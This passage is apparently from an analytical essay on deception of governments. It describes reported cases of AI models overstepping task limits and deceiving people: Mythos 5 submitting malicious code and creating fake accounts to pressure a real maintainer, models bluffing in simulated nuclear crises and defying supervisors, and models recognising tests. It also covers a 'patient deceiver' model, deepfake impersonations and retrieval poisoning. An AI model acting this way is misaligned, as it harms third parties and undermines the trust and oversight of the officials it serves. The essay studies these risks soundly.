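which gives a *V* of about 51. Waiting is worth more than twelve times as much as striking at once, even though the deceiver has only about an even chance of keeping the asset until the large occasion arrives. The threshold follows from the same figures. At stakes *s*, using the asset yields 2*s* and waiting yields −*s* + 0.99*V*, so the deceiver should act once *s* exceeds about 17.

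Axelrod was writing about governments, so applying his model to AI is an inference. An AI adviser with unintended aims may have even more reason to wait than a spymaster. It loses nothing by giving good answers to routine questions, and those answers earn it more trust. If it loses nothing by waiting, *V* rises to about 100.

A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of how an adviser will behave on large ones. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that their adviser is waiting to deceive them on a large matter, and then check 500 of its routine answers and find them all correct. An honest adviser and a waiting one would both pass, so the chance is still 10 per cent. The same result is strong evidence against carelessness, because a model that got one answer in a hundred wrong would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting all 500 right. Officials could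 easily make the mistake of concluding that an accurate adviser must also be loyal.

### Models that bluff in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, offers some evidence on how language models behave as the stakes rise. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

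On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so a false signal could help mainly by shaping the rival's predictions on later turns. Occasionally the game imitated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told.

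The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent of turns for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Gemini. Only Claude's pattern resembles Axelrod's model. At low stakes its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis had turned nuclear, 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had signalled. On turn 40 of one game it signalled nuclear posturing but threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

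Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust in order to exploit it, but the evidence for that motive is weaker than the evidence for the pattern of behaviour. The passage Payne quotes as Claude's acknowledgement attributes an escalation to a catastrophic military position and does not mention Claude's earlier honesty. Claude may have had little reason to bluff in the low-stakes turns. The motive makes little difference to anyone relying on the record, because Claude's behaviour in those turns was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the dangerous ones.

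GPT-5.2's games support the same point, with less deceit. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the nineteenth, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose one, and the accident rule turned that choice into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 turning its reputation into a weapon, but its last signal was accurate, and its opponent, Gemini, went wrong by predicting from its past restraint.

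The obvious objection to using these games as evidence is that Payne cast the models as rivals. A leader in a nuclear crisis is expected to bluff, and the rules gave each model separate boxes for what it announced and what it did. That differs from an adviser lying to the official it works for. If anyone in the experiment resembled that official, it was Payne, and the models wrote out about 780,000 words of reasoning for him. They deceived the rival they had been told to beat, which shows that they can plan a bluff but reveals little about whether they would mislead a user.

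A 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz cite, comes closer to the adviser's position. It tested 12 models in simulated settings where they answered to a supervisor. Models deceived without being instructed to, and launched simulated nuclear strikes against the supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the problem. However, a model that recognises a simulation may treat it as fiction.

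### Models that deceive real people

In July 2026 a model tried to deceive a person outside any game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people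 or organisations.

This had most of the parts of a strategic deception, on a small scale. The model was trying to get a particular decision from its target, the maintainer. The fake accounts were controlled channels that looked like independent people. MI5 used Garbo's imaginary sub-agents in the same way.

AISI's researchers then re-created the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos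 5.

The second finding, that Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and then act against that answer, bears directly on AI advisers, because officials who doubted one would probably begin by asking it questions. The first finding fits the theory of the patient deceiver less well. A model waiting for a large occasion should behave best when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that it was in one. The attack looks more like recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task than a plan to gain trust and exploit it later.

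Such behaviour is common enough for people to track. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots incidents by how deceptive the AI agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Severe cases seem to be rare, at least among the kinds anyone has looked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models, during hacking tests, broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could find a break-in but not a briefing that left out an inconvenient report.

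### How much reassurance the evaluations give

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of this sort. It considers models that are misaligned everywhere separately from models that are misaligned only in some contexts. A model that gave honest advice until the stakes were high enough would be of the second kind. The report concludes that the expected harm from this kind is low, but acknowledges that some forms of it may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

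In October, METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

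The METR team based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the model is not dangerous because it is not capable enough, their reassurance will not last. A government may keep an AI adviser for many years and upgrade the model behind it several times, and each upgrade weakens that argument. Officials would probably transfer their trust in the earlier versions to the new one, much as SOE's trust in its operators carried over to the Germans who had captured them.

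Better test scores may not settle the matter either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to pass. SOE weakened its own check in a cruder way when it reminded a captured operator to use his security checks. Once the people controlling a channel know what the check is, they can try to fake it, so passing it is weaker evidence that the channel can be trusted.

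### No known case inside a government

There seems to be no public case of a model deceiving a government for its own ends. Mythos 5 attacked a software project, and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese cargo did so by mistake. Sceptics can fairly ask why governments should worry most about deception by a trusted AI adviser when forgery and honest error have misled them so often.

One explanation for the lack of known cases is that successful deceptions stay secret. If only one in ten came to light, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that the public knew of none after five had happened. Axelrod's model also predicts a long wait before the first large deception. But this reasoning could excuse any lack of evidence. A government would see years of good service from either an honest adviser or a patient, dishonest one, so the lack of known cases is not evidence for or against the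 theory.

A better objection is that Axelrod's deceiver is a single person with a fixed aim and a good memory, who can recognise a high-stakes occasion. An AI adviser may have none of these advantages. It often starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and its developer may replace it within months. Frequent replacement raises the chance of losing the asset on each occasion, and in the example above, waiting stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches about 25 per cent. But a busy adviser might handle thousands of questions before it is replaced, so the chance per question would be far lower. It also does not need a memory, because a disposition to be honest unless the stakes are high would work separately in every conversation.

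An adviser that saves its deception for a large occasion will find it harder to recognise one. Suppose testers can stage crises that look real, and half of the apparent crises an adviser meets are staged. An adviser that tries to manipulate decision-makers in the first one will give itself away half the time before it does any harm. This works only if the model can't tell staged crises from real ones. Anthropic is unsure how often its models recognise tests, which suggests that nobody should count on the staging to work.

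The two halves of this view therefore have very different support. Englandspiel shows that an enemy can take over a trusted channel and keep it for two years despite repeated warnings, and nothing about AI makes that less plausible. The case that a model might plot against its own government rests only on simulations, some incidents in testing and an argument about incentives. The AISI incident makes an intermediate possibility easier to imagine, in which a model deceives a decision-maker to complete a task that someone else gave it. Mythos 5 created its fake accounts while doing a task that people had given it. An official who asks an AI system to get a proposal past a sceptical minister likewise gives it a target and a reason to mislead, so it could deceive the minister without having any goals of its own.

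## What success rates in past wars can and cannot show

Heuer's view implies that deceptions should usually work, while Jones's implies that most should fail unless the deceiver controls the target's sources. Counting past successes and failures looks like an obvious way to decide between them. *Deception Maxims*, the 1980 paper with the game of phantom sites, contains the best-known count, which seems to favour Heuer heavily.

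The battles in that count come from Barton Whaley, whose *Stratagem* (1969) described 168 cases from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. Ten years later he expanded the list to 232 battles from 20 wars, through 1973. *Deception Maxims* used the longer list, and its main tables cover 224 of the 232 battles.

| Battles | Surprise followed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With deception | 129 of 138 | 93% |
| Without deception | 27 of 86 | 31% |
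| Deception that fitted the target's preconceptions | 106 of 110 | 96% |
| Deception that did not fit them | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| After false alerts | 24 of 26 | 92% |
| Without false alerts | 132 of 198 | 67% |

We cannot tell from the 93 per cent in the first row how likely a deception is to work, because nobody has counted all the deceptions that armies attempted, including the ones that failed.

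### How the battles got onto the list

Whaley's 1969 list included all 68 cases he could find of strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He added 47 smaller battles that involved surprise or deception, and 53 that he picked because they involved neither. He warned readers not to extend his percentages to battles outside the list. *Deception Maxims* likewise calls its tactical cases a convenience sample, meaning they were chosen because they were available, not at random.

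The 31 per cent therefore depends on how many battles with neither deception nor surprise Whaley chose to include. They made up 59 of the 86 battles without deception. If he had included twice as many, the rate would have been 19 per cent. Whaley himself described this group as "grossly under-represented".

Whaley sensibly defined deception and surprise independently. A battle counted as a deception if one side tried to mislead the other, and as a surprise if the victim had not predicted the action, so either could occur without the other. But he did not search for deceptions and surprises separately. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalls that only six cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of thumb of looking for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, and then trying to verify them.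 This is a good way to find forgotten deceptions, but it makes a deception that surprised nobody much less likely to get onto the list.

This kind of search could produce a large gap even if deception had no effect. Imagine 100 battles that ended in surprise and 100 that did not, with deception in 60 of each. A historian who searches the first group more thoroughly might find 54 of its 60 deceptions but only 18 of the 60 in the second. The historian's table would then show surprise in 54 of the 72 battles where deception was recorded (75 per cent) and in 46 of the 128 where it was not (36 per cent).

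Whaley's casualty figures have a similar problem. After he removed the most extreme tenth of cases, the side that began the operation inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one it suffered when it had both deceived and surprised the enemy, 2.0 when it had achieved surprise without deception, and 1.1 when it had achieved neither. These ratios come closer to measuring the benefit of deception, but Whaley also treated lopsided casualties as a clue that surprise or deception had been present, so part of the pattern may come from how he identified cases.

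Commanders' ability may also explain the gap. A general who deceives the enemy probably also moves fast and keeps secrets well, and might achieve surprise without deception. Whaley names MacArthur, Rommel and Dayan among the few modern commanders who personally understood deception, and all three were also known for speed. The type of operation explains less of the gap. Deception was much more common in amphibious landings than in land battles, but the gap remains among land battles alone, where surprise followed in 46 of 50 cases with deception and 26 of 75 without.

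### How many missing failures would matter

Failed deceptions leave fewer traces than successful ones. If the target never noticed the false story, the target's files contain nothing about it, and the deceiver's officers have little reason to describe it in their memoirs. Whaley had to rely on memoirs and other published sources because he finished his study shortly before the British and American governments began to open their secret files.

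If *x* failures went unrecorded, the rate for deception becomes 129/(138 + *x*). It falls from 93 per cent to 50 per cent when *x* is 120, and to the 31 per cent found without deception when *x* is about 273. Missing 120 failures over 20 wars would mean missing an average of six per war. That does not seem far-fetched, since the Second World War was one of them. Whaley thought that the British successes owed more to the "sheer frequency" of their attempts than to ingenuity. If so, the British probably had many failures too.

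It is less plausible that 273 failures are missing, which would be about 14 per war. Even that number is too low to cancel out deception's advantage, because the data also leave out battles with neither deception nor surprise, and there must have been far more than the 59 recorded in 20 wars. If there were 590, the rate of surprise without deception would drop from 31 per cent to about 4 per cent, and it would take roughly 2,800 missing failures to bring the rate for deception down that far. So deception probably did make surprise more likely. The data are much too weak to show by how much, or whether a typical attempt had a 90 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of working.

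Whaley did not always follow his own warnings. Elsewhere in the book he writes that the deceiver almost always succeeds, however skilled the victim is at deception, and calls this "the irrefutable conclusion of the historical evidence".

### Operation Cockade

Operation Cockade is an example of the kind of failure that gets left out. In the summer of 1943 the Allies were not ready to invade France, but they wanted Germany to think they were, so that German divisions would stay in western Europe instead of going to Italy or Russia. The plan had three parts. In Starkey, British and Canadian troops would appear ready to land near Boulogne in early September. Wadham was an imaginary American landing in Brittany, and Tindall was an imaginary attack on Norway. The planners also hoped Starkey would draw the German air force into a large battle over the Channel.

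On 9 September a convoy sailed towards the French coast and turned back. Few German aircraft came out to meet it. The German high command had been moving divisions out of France during the summer and continued to do so.

The Germans had little reason to react. Most of the Allied landing craft were in the Mediterranean, the Royal Navy refused to risk battleships for Starkey, and the bomber commanders, who preferred to bomb Germany, gave it far fewer aircraft than the planners had asked for. The visible preparations therefore looked too small for an invasion. Propagandists also had to hint at a landing without encouraging the French resistance to rise, because no army was coming to support it. Germany needed troops more urgently in Italy than at Boulogne, where Starkey threatened a landing. Italy's surrender became public on 8 September, and the Allies landed at Salerno on the day the Starkey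 convoy sailed.

In Jones's terms, the Allies controlled the agents but not how German observers interpreted what they saw in the harbours. In Heuer's terms, the story contradicted what the high command expected for 1943. The 1944 story was about much the same stretch of coast, but by then the Allies had a real army in England and Hitler expected an invasion.

Cockade has no entry of its own among the 115 cases of surprise or deception that Whaley wrote up in 1969. His rules would have allowed it, because he included a few deceptions with no real attack behind them, such as an American feint off the Korean coast in 1952. How many failures Cockade would add is also unclear. Germany kept a large garrison in Norway, so a generous coder might score Tindall, the Norwegian part of Cockade, as a success, although Hitler had his own reasons for keeping troops there.

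Starkey failed, and Allied bombing in support of it killed several hundred people in the French town of Le Portel. Deceptions that failed to surprise look nearly harmless in Whaley's casualty table, with a ratio of 1.3 in the deceiver's favour, but that figure comes from five cases and counts only the two armies' casualties.

### Surprise and belief

The table records whether the victim was surprised, not whether it believed the deception story. An enemy that never heard the story and failed to notice the attack still counts as a success for deception. The table also misses what deception achieves once surprise in the ordinary sense is over, which is when Fortitude mattered most, after the Normandy landings. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison argued that Normandy was only a tactical surprise because the Germans were expecting an invasion, but Whaley counted it as a strategic one.

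Two sources can also rate almost the same deception differently. The US Army's manual from the 1980s lists seven failed deceptions, beginning with Albion, a German plan to disguise the build-up against Russia in 1941. Part of the plan was to pretend that eight infantry divisions would land in south-east England after an airborne assault. The Germans held visible exercises but had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry the assault force, and the manual describes the threat as unbelievable. Whaley, however, counts Germany's long-running invasion hoax, which overlapped with Albion, as a success, because the British kept fearing an invasion for more than a year after Hitler had called it off. Both verdicts are defensible, and Stalin, whom Albion was also meant to mislead, was surprised in June 1941 in any case.

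Whaley was never comfortable with his measure of surprise. He thought surprise was always a matter of degree, and that both sides in every battle probably meet something unexpected. A table that sorts battles only by whether surprise occurred doesn't show how much each side was surprised.

### What happened to the figures afterwards

The US Army manual made some of these figures part of doctrine but misreports one. It says that deception combined with false alerts achieved surprise 92 per cent of the time, while deception without false alerts achieved it 67 per cent. But the 67 per cent figure covers every battle without a false alert, including those with no deception.

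The manual also reports that surprise followed in all 23 cases that had both deception and false alerts. Excluding those cases from the 138 battles with deception, 129 of which had surprise, leaves 106 surprises in 115 battles. Surprise therefore followed deception without false alerts 92 per cent of the time, so false alerts added about 8 percentage points, not 25.

Many false alerts were not deliberate. In the 1969 data, attackers postponed 44 per cent of operations, usually because of weather or poor administration. In at least 5 of the 17 surprises that followed false alarms, some of the earlier warnings had been correct when the source sent them. The cry-wolf effect may well be real, but these cases are poor evidence that a deceiver can produce it at will.

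Researchers have done little independent checking since. In 2007 Whaley knew of three substantial analyses inspired by his book and no true attempt to repeat the work. One, by William Harris at the RAND Corporation, was based on a critique of the book, and the others reused the data. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985) looked for lessons for US Army divisions, but still took the tactical battles with neither surprise nor deception from a separate list. Reanalyzing the same battles cannot correct for how they were chosen.

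Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* drew 40 historical battles at random and found that armies used deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations, whereas earlier estimates had been above 80 per cent. The share is 62 per cent in the 224 battles behind the table and 84 per cent in Whaley's strategic cases. Higher shares are to be expected in both, because those lists were built around deception and surprise.

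Skeffington measured how often armies use deception, not how often it works, and 40 battles would be too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If 16 of them involved deception and it worked in 12, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. A random sample of battles would also miss Cockade, because no battle followed it. It might be better to trace the outcome of every plan in one deception staff's files, although the result would apply only to that staff and its enemies.

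The evidence from more recent wars is mostly qualitative. Toroi (2024), in *Dissecting Deception Operations*, judges that successful deception has become both harder and more important on battlefields full of sensors. This may be right, but there is no reliable earlier success rate to check it against.

### What the four views can take from this

This leaves the view that leaders are easily deceived without its most impressive number. The comparison between deceptions that fitted the target's preconceptions (96 per cent succeeded) and those that did not (81 per cent) is weak support too, because there were only four failures in each group. If the coders had scored two of the failures in the smaller group as surprises, its success rate would have been 90 per cent instead of 81. The coders also knew how each battle had ended, and once a target has fallen for a story, it is easy to conclude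 that it had been expecting something of the kind. Taken at face value, a success rate of 81 per cent against the target's expectations would suggest that preconceptions matter less than Heuer thought.

A high success rate could also be found even if deception is hard. Armies tend to attempt a deception when they think they have the means, so the list mostly records deceivers who had some access to the enemy's sources. If AI makes deception easier to attempt, people with much less access will try, and the success rate could fall while the number of successes rises. For example, ten attempts at 90 per cent produce nine successes, while 200 attempts at 10 per cent produce 20.

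Whaley intended his data to test the third view, that governments mostly mislead themselves. He compared how often surprise came from deception and how often from the natural noise that Wohlstetter described, and concluded that deception explained most cases. He even reclassified Pearl Harbor, Wohlstetter's own case, as mainly the result of a skilful Japanese deception. In the later data, deception was present in 129 of the 156 surprises. But finding a deception does not show that it caused the surprise. Stalin's case would be among the 129 whether or not the German stories changed his mind. The 27 surprises without any known deception do at least show that governments can be surprised without an enemy deceiving them.

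The 1969 list offers almost no evidence for the view that a trusted AI adviser is the main danger, because it consists largely of attacks by one army on another. It has no entry for Englandspiel, which did its damage without a battle, as a false channel into a ministry might.

Public counts of deepfakes have the opposite bias. Successful wartime deceptions became famous after the war, while a deepfake usually gets onto a list because somebody exposed it. Suppose 100 forgeries reach officials, who believe 30 of them. If outsiders learn of 60 of the rejected forgeries but only 3 of the believed ones, the public record will show 3 successes in 63 cases, or about 5 per cent, when the real rate was 30 per cent. Anyone who compared that 5 per cent with Whaley's 93 per cent would conclude that governments have become much harder to fool, even if the only change was in which cases came to light.

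## Whether AI gives deceivers the access and feedback they used to lack

In 1944 the Allies could reach the German command through agents it trusted. Their story was believable and consistent, and decrypted messages showed them whether the Germans accepted it. Easy forgery helps make a story believable. Its effect on access, consistency and feedback is less obvious, and Jones and Lindsay would expect a deceiver to be short of all three.

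### Reaching an official

Probably the most serious impersonation on record was done without AI. On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen from a Pakistani militant group began attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, senior members of Zardari's staff skipped the usual checks and put him through. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the people behind the attacks.

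Pakistan put its air force on highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. The government sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to fetch the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, and a security official told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied making any such call. He had spoken only to Qureshi that day, and Qureshi confirmed that their conversation had been cordial. The alarm eased after about 24 hours.

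Much of this comes from unnamed Pakistani officials, and The Financial Express's *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008) reports that Mukherjee complained that Pakistan had leaked the story. But a diplomat who knew about the calls confirmed the story to Reuters, in a report carried by RFE/RL.

India did not give a consistent account either. According to leaked American cables reported in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an Indian official told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari, then withdrew this two days later. The ambassador suspected that the official had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari called. A year later, Dawn named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who was in a Karachi prison for killing the journalist Daniel Pearl and had a mobile phone in his cell.

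If Dawn was right, a prisoner with a phone got a nuclear-armed state to change its military posture. He had no controlled channels or feedback, but his target already feared an Indian attack, which Heuer would expect to help the deception, and the target's staff were too rushed to check. A caller using the same name also tried to reach Rice, and American checks stopped him.

Leah Walker's *Playing Telephone* (2022) lists about twenty successful hoax calls to leaders and other senior figures since 2003. Two Miami radio hosts reached Hugo Chávez by posing as Fidel Castro, and then reached Castro by posing as Chávez. Most of the other calls were by Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo known as Vovan and Lexus. They reached the British defence secretary in March 2022 after someone claiming to work for the Ukrainian embassy emailed a different department, which forwarded the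 message. Walker concluded that the lapses that let the calls through were mostly procedural. She also thought leaders probably overestimate how well they know one another. Pranksters publish the calls that work, so her list can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

### Impersonation with AI

Some calls that people blamed on AI may not have used it. In June 2022, at least four European mayors spoke by video to someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Vienna's mayor was convinced enough to issue a press release with photographs (Fortune, 2022). Berlin's mayor became suspicious, partly because the caller wanted to speak Russian through an interpreter, although Klitschko speaks fluent German. German journalists later concluded that the callers had probably reused footage from a real interview.

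The case of Ben Cardin is stronger evidence. In September 2024, when he chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Cardin accepted an emailed invitation to a Zoom call with Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that the caller's face and voice matched Kuleba's, but his questions were out of character. He asked for Cardin's views on the coming US election and pressed him on firing long-range missiles into Russia, saying, "I need to know your answer." Cardin's side ended the call, and the State Department established that the caller was not Kuleba, according to a Senate security notice quoted in Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator*.

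In June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) cites a US official who said the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

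The impostors did better in 2026. In May a caller posing as Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, spoke to Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's chief adviser, who knows Umerov. Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026) reports Matulionis saying afterwards that the caller had apparently used AI to copy the voice and that he had been "almost convinced". The Lithuanians at first thought the phone number was right too, but only its last four digits matched. Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026) adds that they checked with their Ukrainian counterparts after the call. Vovan and Lexus published a recording in July. An Estonian presidential adviser reportedly received a call from the same impostor.

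The duo also fooled Thanos Dokos, the Greek prime minister's national security adviser, on live video. "I could see him, the way I see you now," Dokos told a television interviewer. The prime minister's office blamed "highly advanced artificial intelligence technology". Kuznetsov ridiculed this in To Vima's *Russian Pranksters Mock Athens Over Dokos Hoax Call*, saying that the pair had simply written to Dokos's office from a Gmail address and received an answer. Both sides had a motive for their version, since an advanced attack excuses the Greek government and a simple one embarrasses it. They may also both be right. Karatrantos (2026), a Greek security researcher, attributes the deception to a combination of social engineering, technology and careful preparation.

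The email got the impostors into the meeting, and the face probably kept Dokos talking. In most of these cases, too, the callers gained access by ordinary means, such as a plausible email or, when someone impersonated the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles in 2025, what seems to have been a stolen contact list. AI then let them keep up the impersonation through a longer conversation, as Walker had predicted. Impostors don't always need AI even for that. Res Publica's *Pranked by the Kremlin* describes how Vovan and Lexus fooled the Iranian exile Reza Pahlavi in March 2026 by posing as advisers to the German chancellor, with Stolyarov wearing a fake moustache and calling himself Adolf.

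None of the calls made with AI is known to have changed a government decision. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the callers seem to have wanted embarrassing quotations. Nobody is known to have used a cloned voice during a crisis to try what the 2008 caller did.

### Forged media in three wars

In March 2022, hackers put a fake video of Zelensky surrendering on a Ukrainian television station's website. The video was poorly placed to deceive people. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, the head didn't fit the body well, and Zelensky responded with his own video the same day. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

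The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 produced better fakes. In one video, a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Another forgery persuaded a senior official. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistani air force the undisputed king of the skies. The headline came from a forged front page, apparently made with AI, that had been circulating online. Dar believed a flattering claim that he had good reason to want to be true, which is a mild example of Magruder's principle. But a ceasefire had been in force for days when he spoke, and the forgery affected only his speech.

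Far more AI material appeared during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. It included invented explosions in Tel Aviv and satellite pictures of damage to American bases. Brookings, a Washington think tank, analysed the notes that users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts. More than 5,000 notes mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. Notes mentioning AI made up 7 to 8 per cent of all notes in the two months before the analysis, compared with 1.5 per cent around the 2024 US election. A note that mentions AI may be wrong, so these figures measure suspicion of AI as much as its use.

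Much of the pro-Iranian material exaggerated Iran's successes, and Brookings thinks Tehran hoped to wear down American public support for the war. If so, the campaign targeted millions of voters, and it might eventually change a president's decision through polls and elections even if he believed none of the fakes. Brookings cites no official who acted on a fake.

Satellite pictures could matter more to officials, who rely on them to find out what an enemy is doing. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a Swiss defence report, distinguishes between images as sensor output and as propaganda. A forged satellite picture on social media is propaganda, even if it looks like sensor output. A government with its own satellites can check it against its own picture of the same place. To put a forgery into the government's own collection, the deceiver would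 have to break into the system between the satellite and the analyst, and skill at making images does not help with that.

States forged satellite images before they had AI. In July 2014 Russia published images supposedly showing Ukrainian missile launchers near the place where Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down. Outside analysts found signs that someone had altered and misdated the images, which seem to have persuaded few Western governments.

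AI removes one of the defender's easiest checks. People who fake war footage often reuse an old photograph, and investigators can expose them by finding the original. Meier points out that a generated image has no original to find. This hurts journalists and governments without their own satellites the most.

### Keeping the story straight

Contradictions become harder to avoid as a deception grows. Twenty false reports contain 190 pairs that could contradict each other. If each pair has an independent 1 per cent chance of a visible contradiction, the chance that the whole set has none is only about 15 per cent (0.99¹⁹⁰). If the chance per pair falls to 0.1 per cent, that figure rises to 83 per cent. MI5 needed case officers with careful records to keep the reports of Garbo's imaginary sub-agents consistent. A language model can compare each new report with all the earlier ones in minutes,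 which probably helps deceivers with small staffs.

A fraud in Singapore shows that deceivers can now forge a whole group of people on a video call. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) reports that the victim received a WhatsApp message, supposedly from the cabinet secretary, inviting them to meet the prime minister. The Zoom meeting that followed was about the Strait of Hormuz. According to the South China Morning Post, its forged participants included the prime minister, the president, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment company BlackRock. A few months earlier, fraudsters had used AI video calls to impersonate Japan's defence minister, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning* (2026).

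The victim in Singapore may have felt that a dozen important people were confirming the same thing. In Jones's terms they were one channel, because every face came through the same link. A phone call to any of the people being impersonated would have exposed the deception.

Deceivers have also made one source look like many without AI. Meier retells the Soviet campaign to blame AIDS on the US Army. The claim appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983, two East German biologists supplied supposed proof in 1986, and the American network CBS mentioned it in 1987. At each step the claim looked better supported, and its origin became harder to trace. AI could write the newspaper article and the scientific paper in an afternoon, but it could not supply a network like CBS that viewers already trusted.

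Forged reports can agree perfectly with one another and still contradict what the target learns from its own patrols, satellites and spies. Germany's record of invented Allied divisions was useful to the Allies in 1944 because Germany had so little else to compare it with.

### Planting material for AI systems to read

A deceiver might write for the AI system an official consults rather than for the official. According to a U.S. Army War College podcast (2026), adversaries are already good at "polluting specific AI platforms". Researchers who have tried to measure the effect disagree about its size.

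Much of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of Russian sites that republish Kremlin claims in huge quantities and have few human readers. The network also spread the prank call that Vovan and Lexus made to Greenland's foreign minister in March 2026. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and 33 per cent of the answers repeated the falsehood. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025) and found disinformation in only about 5 per cent of answers and links to the network in 8 per cent.

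The questions probably explain much of the difference, because NewsGuard included leading questions and some written as if by a person who wanted propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly when reliable sources had written little about the subject. This matters for governments because intelligence analysts often ask about such subjects, for example the cargo of a particular ship. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese cargo in 2026 was combining open sources with classified ones, so a text planted on the public web could in principle reach a secret report the same way.

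Laboratory attacks succeed much more often. In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) added five false texts for each chosen question to a collection of millions, and the system that searched the collection then gave the false answer about 90 per cent of the time. But they knew the questions in advance. A deceiver with the same technique and access to the collection who correctly guessed an official's question one time in ten would succeed only about 9 per cent of the time.

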